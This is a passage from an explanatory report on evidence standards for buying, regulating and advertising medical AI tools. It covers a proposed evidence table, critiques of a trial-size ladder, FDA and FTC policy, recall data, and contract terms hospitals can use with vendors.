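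For accuracy figures, the buyer can record the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept in the hospital's own silent test, and use those shares instead of Epic's once there are enough of them. Each kind of claim needs its own record, because a buyer who averaged them all together might find that vendors were right half the time, and would then doubt accurate test results and believe unrealistic launch dates.

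## Set evidence standards for buying, approving and advertising AI

A hospital eventually has to sign an AI vendor's contract or turn it down, while a forecaster can give a claim a 40% chance of being true and wait for more evidence. Regulators must also decide whether to clear a device, and advertisers whether to print a figure. They should all decide how much evidence is enough before they see the results, because almost any result can look sufficient to a buyer who already likes the product.

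The amount of evidence required should depend on the claim and on the harm an error could do. An error is most dangerous when it could badly hurt a patient and nobody is likely to catch it first. An AI scribe that records the wrong drug can do serious harm, but the doctor has a chance to correct the note. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone at home to wait until morning, nobody is there to check the advice.

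### A minimum for each kind of claim

The standards in the table are an original proposal, and no regulator or professional body has adopted them. Each is based on a failure of a real product or its advertising.

| Claim | Least evidence | If errors could seriously harm patients | Failure behind the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test performance | A written account of the test: version, choice of cases, comparison, definition of success | Also cases the vendor had never seen, graded by outsiders | Microsoft's "four times" came from doctors who could not look anything up |
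| Almost no errors | The number of errors and of cases checked, with at least 3,000 cases for a claim of 1 in 1,000 | Also planted errors, to measure how many the checker misses | Pieces advertised 1 in 100,000 without publishing its counts |
| Performance elsewhere | Outside tests of the same version at two or more hospitals | Also a silent test on the buyer's own patients | Epic's first sepsis model scored 0.63 at Michigan |
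| Routine use | Monthly usage figures from hospitals that have been live for a year | Also a plan for working without the product | Annalise.ai's "available" was about a year early, and another supplier went bankrupt |
| Benefit to the work | A comparison group and logged times | Also evidence that staff did not miss more cases | Advertisers promised an hour a day from scribes, and the measured average was 16 minutes |
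| Benefit to patients | A randomized trial that measures health, or a step that other research links to health | The same, with enough patients to detect an increase in harm | Faster X-ray reports did not lead to faster diagnosis in LungIMPACT |

The evidence has to support the claim that the decision depends on, which may not be the company's boldest claim. For example, the MASAI trial justifies buying mammography software to save radiologists' time, even though it did not measure deaths. A good test score alone justifies only the next step in evaluation, such as a silent test.

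Requiring two hospitals is a compromise. One is too few, because the first sepsis model's accuracy varied widely even within a single network, but requiring ten would rule out nearly every new product.

A standard should also let good products through. A hospital that wanted Epic's second sepsis model when it came out in 2022 would have found no outside tests. Under this proposal, it would have had to wait for some or accept its own silent test instead. The silent test is the better choice, and the delay is tolerable. At the sepsis rate in the Tufts hospitals, the test would need about 3,000 stays to include 100 patients with sepsis, and a large hospital has that many within a couple of months.

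Most of this evidence is cheap enough for small companies to produce. A written account of a test takes a few days' work, and a silent test mainly takes the hospital's time. Only a claim of benefit to patients requires a trial, and a company that can't afford one can choose not to make that claim. Public funders can also pay for trials, as they did for MASAI. In England's chest-imaging program, 66 trusts were going to switch on the software at different times anyway. If NHS England had chosen the order at random, the rollout could have served as a trial.

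### The ladder proposed in PLOS Digital Health

Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues found outcome studies for only three AI devices, and they propose a stricter system. Before clearance, a company would test its device on past data from a diverse group of patients and report their demographics. Around the time of clearance, it would study the device in normal clinical work with at least 500 patients, using safety and usability measures fixed in advance. After clearance, it would have to run a trial at several centers with at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes such as death, complications or quality of life.

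The order makes sense because the cheap tests come first and can stop a bad product early. The fixed numbers are harder to defend. Lunde and colleagues justify the figure of 500 by noting that 73.5% of the registered trials they found were smaller, but this only shows that current trials are small. Among 500 patients at the Tufts hospitals, about 17 would develop sepsis, and an estimate of sensitivity based on 17 cases could be off by more than 20 percentage points either way.

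Two thousand patients can also be far too few. Suppose 10% of patients die without a tool and 8% die with it. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have only about a 35% chance of detecting that improvement. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 6,400 patients in total. In breast screening, only three or four of 2,000 women would have an interval cancer. But if a stroke tool cut the share of patients left disabled from 50% to 40%, fewer than 800 patients would give the same 80% chance. A regulator would do better to name the smallest benefit worth having and calculate the number of patients from that.

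The ladder also makes little allowance for risk. Testing all 1,357 devices in trials of 2,000 patients each would require 2.7 million participants, many of them to test software that only automates a measurement. It's more reasonable to reserve outcome trials for products that claim to improve health or could seriously damage it.

### Standards already in use

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, has an evidence framework for digital products. NHS England has issued guidance on AI scribes. Two guidelines, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI, cover how to report studies of medical AI.

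| Standard | What it asks for | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder by Lunde and colleagues | Past data, then 500 patients, then a trial of 2,000 | No |
| NICE evidence standards framework, extended to AI in 2022 | More evidence for software that diagnoses or guides treatment than for software that saves staff time, plus a plan to track performance | No, but an NHS buyer can insist on it |
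| NHS England's scribe guidance, 2025 | A clinical safety case, data protection checks and, for many products, registration as a medical device | The guidance is advice, but the safety standards it cites are mandatory in England |
| DECIDE-AI, 2022 | Reports of early studies in live care should describe the users, how they used the output, and errors | Only where a journal or funder requires it |
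| CONSORT-AI, 2020 | Reports of randomized trials should give the AI's version, how staff handled its inputs and output, and an analysis of errors | Only where a journal or funder requires it |

NICE's framework is the closest to the proposal above because it also matches the evidence it requires to what the product does. Meeting it doesn't mean NICE has approved the product.

The English safety standards require the supplier and the hospital each to list what could go wrong and have a clinician sign off on the remaining risk, but they don't set a maximum error rate. A scribe company could therefore list "records the wrong drug" as a hazard, name the doctor's review as the safeguard, and comply. This process is useful, but Ontario's buyers would not have learned from it which scribes got the drug wrong.

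DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI cover what researchers report, so a careful report on a useless product can satisfy either one. Buyers can still use them to check a trial report quickly. If the report doesn't name the software version, the buyer can't tell whether the result applies to the product on sale. Lunde and colleagues want journals and funders to enforce CONSORT-AI, which would burden companies very little.

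### Where the FDA stands

The FDA has no separate rules for generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, requests comments and does not change policy. The paper sorts software by how independently it acts and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) by the law firm Covington. The FDA also suggests assessing a device's competency before sale, much as the medical profession assesses physicians. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much testing each level of risk would require.

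RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, and that their advice conflicted. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) says the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives the business view in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which warns that rules that are too loose or too strict could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

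The FDA may release draft advice on generative AI fairly soon. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include drafting that advice and finishing its general guidance on AI devices, which has been in draft since January 2025.

A lot of medical software never reaches the FDA. US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, give its recommendations to a health professional, and let that person review the reasons for them instead of relying mainly on the software. The guidance is not binding, but it suggests how the agency would probably treat some common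 products.

| Product | Does the FDA regulate it as a device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray software | Yes | It analyzes a medical image |
| An alert that calls staff to a patient with suspected sepsis | Probably | Staff have little time to review the reasons |
| A blood clot risk score that uses routine measurements and shows its reasons | Possibly not | A doctor can check it before acting |
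| An AI scribe | Often not | The FDA has treated some documentation software as administrative |
| A symptom chatbot for patients | Unclear | The exclusion covers only advice to professionals |

The 2026 revision gave companies slightly more freedom. Software can now recommend a single option where only one is clinically appropriate, whereas under the 2022 version it was expected to offer a list. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate" and that the guidance does not address AI or tools for consumers. Covington does not consider the revision a fundamental change. A hospital buying a scribe or a risk score may well be the first outsider to check the product, so the hospital's own evidence standard matters more than it would for a device the FDA has reviewed.

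### Recalls and missing validation

If weak evidence before sale leads to problems afterward, devices without clinical testing should have more recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of those events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. In a recall, the company often corrects a device in use rather than removing it.

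Only 3.4% of AI devices had a recall in their first year. That is lower than the 43% of recalls that came in a device's first year, because most devices never had a recall and the 60 that did averaged three each. Some of the newest devices had also been on sale for less than a year when the study ended, so any recalls they had could only have come in their first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. If 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, about 10% of those without it would.

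The difference doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls. Many AI devices are scanners or other machines with some AI inside. A company may get such a machine cleared on engineering tests alone, and the machine's moving parts can fail. Lin and colleagues list recalls for lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, for noise that could damage hearing, and for a faulty lock that prevented scanning. No test of the algorithm would have found these problems. Recalls also cluster heavily, with one device accounting for 27 of the 113 in their data.

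Recalls were linked even more strongly to the type of company than to validation. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect pressure from investors to launch early. But large companies also tend to sell more units, which gives faults more chances to appear, and they may be better at reporting them. The researchers took validation status from the FDA's summaries, so they would count a tested device as untested if its summary didn't mention the testing.

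Still, 109 of the 182 events involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and better testing might have caught some of them. A buyer can reasonably treat missing validation as a warning sign and ask the vendor what testing it did, but the evidence doesn't justify refusing the product on that ground alone.

### When the trial takes longer than the software lasts

Companies run so few trials partly because their software changes before a trial ends. A vendor that updates its software every four months will have released six new versions by the end of a two-year trial.

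But much of what a trial shows still applies after the product is updated. A trial of a sepsis alert tests whether the alert is correct, whether doctors change what they do, and whether earlier treatment helps. An update mainly affects the accuracy of the alert. In LungIMPACT, a better model wouldn't have shortened the waits that came after the report. So repeating the accuracy test is enough after most updates. A new trial makes sense if the update changes how doctors use the product, for example by replacing a score with one firm recommendation.

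Retesting is quick if the hospital keeps a private set of cases. Suppose the old version gets 430 of 500 stored cases right and the new one gets 440. The new version could have fixed 35 errors and introduced 25 others. A clinician should look at those 25, because staff have learned where they can trust the old version and may not notice where the new one is less reliable.

The FDA already accepts something similar, called a predetermined change control plan. A company describes in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. The first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington. They are harder to apply to a product built on another company's language model, because the vendor may not control when that model changes. In a discussion paper, the FDA asks whether contracts or technical controls could help vendors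 detect such updates.

The harder objection is that patients may die while everyone waits for evidence. A hypothetical hospital group is considering a tool with a 25% chance of saving 12 lives a year and a 75% chance of causing two deaths a year by distracting staff. The table is based on the assumption that a one-year trial would settle whether the tool saves lives or causes deaths.

| Policy | Expected lives saved in year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
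|---|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere without a trial | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Wait for someone else's trial | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Use it in half the hospitals, chosen at random, then decide | 0.75 | 3.0 | 3.75 |

Waiting does lose lives in year 1, as the objection says. But using the tool everywhere loses as many in year 2, because the group never learns whether to stop. Using it in half the hospitals saves more lives than either by the end of year 2. Real trials are rarely so decisive, and if the likely harm were greater, even a partial rollout would be wrong until the tool had passed a silent test.

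Regulators could do the same through staged approval. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data by a deadline. In its paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterward.

Staged approval helps only if the second stage happens. The recall data are discouraging, because 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. If follow-up is that slow for known faults, it could be even slower for a study that might hurt sales. The expiry should therefore be automatic. The FDA might also need new powers to enforce its ideas about monitoring after sale, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*.

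### What advertisers have to prove

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, requires companies to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for health claims. Qualified people must have done the research objectively, using methods their profession accepts, and the company must have the results before it makes the claim. In its 2022 guidance, which covers health apps and diagnostic tests, the commission generally expects randomized trials in people, according to Cooley's *FTC Revises Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023). Such trials suit claims that a product benefits its users, but for a claim that an app detects an illness, a comparison with a reliable diagnostic test is usually more relevant.

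The FTC (2024) applied the rule to AI in a letter to HeHealth, whose Calmara app looked for sexually transmitted infections in photographs. HeHealth advertised accuracy of up to 94.4% for more than ten conditions, but the researchers in its main study had trained and tested the model on only four infections. Some of the photographs came from people who had never had a laboratory test to confirm whether they were infected. There were few test images, and four of the five researchers worked for HeHealth or had taken consulting fees from it. FTC staff also worried that the app would miss infections without visible symptoms, a serious weakness because people use it to decide whether a partner is safe.

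HeHealth agreed to withdraw its apps, remove the claims and refund US customers with unfulfilled purchases. The FTC then closed the case, partly because the app had few users, without deciding whether the company had broken the law. As with the Pieces settlement, there is no official finding that the advertised figure was false.

By late 2026 the rule was still in place, but its legal basis had become less certain. Xlear, which sells a sinus product, asked a federal court in Utah to declare that the law doesn't require such evidence. According to *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* (Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), the judge dismissed the case as premature without ruling on that question. The judge also noted that the 2022 guidance does not have the force of law.

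In March 2026 a federal appeals court made enforcement harder by ruling that the FTC must bring false advertising cases in federal court instead of before its own administrative judges. The ruling applies only in that court's region for now, but Simpson Thacher expects companies elsewhere to raise the same objection (*The Ad Standard*, 2026). The FTC has also softened some of its positions. A recent settlement with a telehealth company set a more flexible requirement for evidence, according to Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program*. Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply* reports that in December 2025 the commission withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation.

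The FTC is still bringing cases. Its chairman ordered a health care task force in March, according to Debevoise's *FTC Developments Impacting Healthcare Enforcement and False Advertising Challenges* (2026). In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring three firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service. It also finalized a $750,000 order over claims that supplements made children taller. Neither case involved medical AI, so a hospital shouldn't assume that anyone has checked a vendor's advertisement just because it is still running.

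A company that wants to stay well within the rule can print the qualification next to the figure. ScreenPoint's headline about MASAI could have said that radiologists did 44% less reading, with no significant change in interval cancers, which would still have been an excellent result to advertise.

### Terms to put in the contract

A hospital can write its own evidence standard into the purchase contract without waiting for regulators. The most useful term makes the main payment depend on the product passing a test that the hospital runs on its own recent patients. The hospital can pay the vendor a small fixed fee for connecting the software, so that a young company doesn't have to finance months of work, and owe nothing more if the product fails.

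The contract should set a separate minimum score for accuracy, so that good marks for price or privacy can't make up for a bad result, as they could in Ontario. The minimum has to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital checks 300 of a scribe's notes and rejects the product if it finds a single severe error. A good scribe that makes one severe error per 1,000 notes would fail 26% of the time. If the hospital allows one error, that scribe fails only 4% of the time. A scribe that makes a severe error in 2% of its notes would pass only 2% of the time under the same rule. Both sides should agree on what "severe" means before anyone reads the notes.

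The hospital can ask the vendor for 30 days' notice of updates, time to test each new version on the hospital's stored cases, and the right to keep the old version until the new one passes. Security fixes need an exception, because delaying them could expose patients' data. The vendor should also have to report changes to any language model it rents from another company.

Hospitals that monitor an AI tool need a threshold for investigating it. If 15% of a tool's alerts are normally correct and staff receive 200 a month, about 30 will be correct in a typical month. The count would fall to 20 or lower by chance in only about 3% of months, so a count that low is a good reason to investigate. This method fails when staff respond to an alert and prevent the illness it predicted. If a doctor gives a flagged patient a drug that stops a blood clot from forming, the alert will look like a false alarm.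 For such tools, the hospital can have a clinician review a random sample of alerts and judge whether each was reasonable at the time.

Finally, the hospital should be able to leave the contract without a penalty if the product falls below the minimum and the vendor doesn't fix it within, say, 60 days. It should get its data back in a usable form, even if the vendor goes bankrupt. The contract should also settle who pays to reconnect the software if the hospital changes its records system, as MD Anderson did during its Watson project. If the vendor has promised a trial, the contract can end automatically after 18 months unless the results arrive, much like a time-limited clearance. A large vendor may refuse these terms to a small hospital, but refusing will be harder if a dozen hospitals negotiate together.
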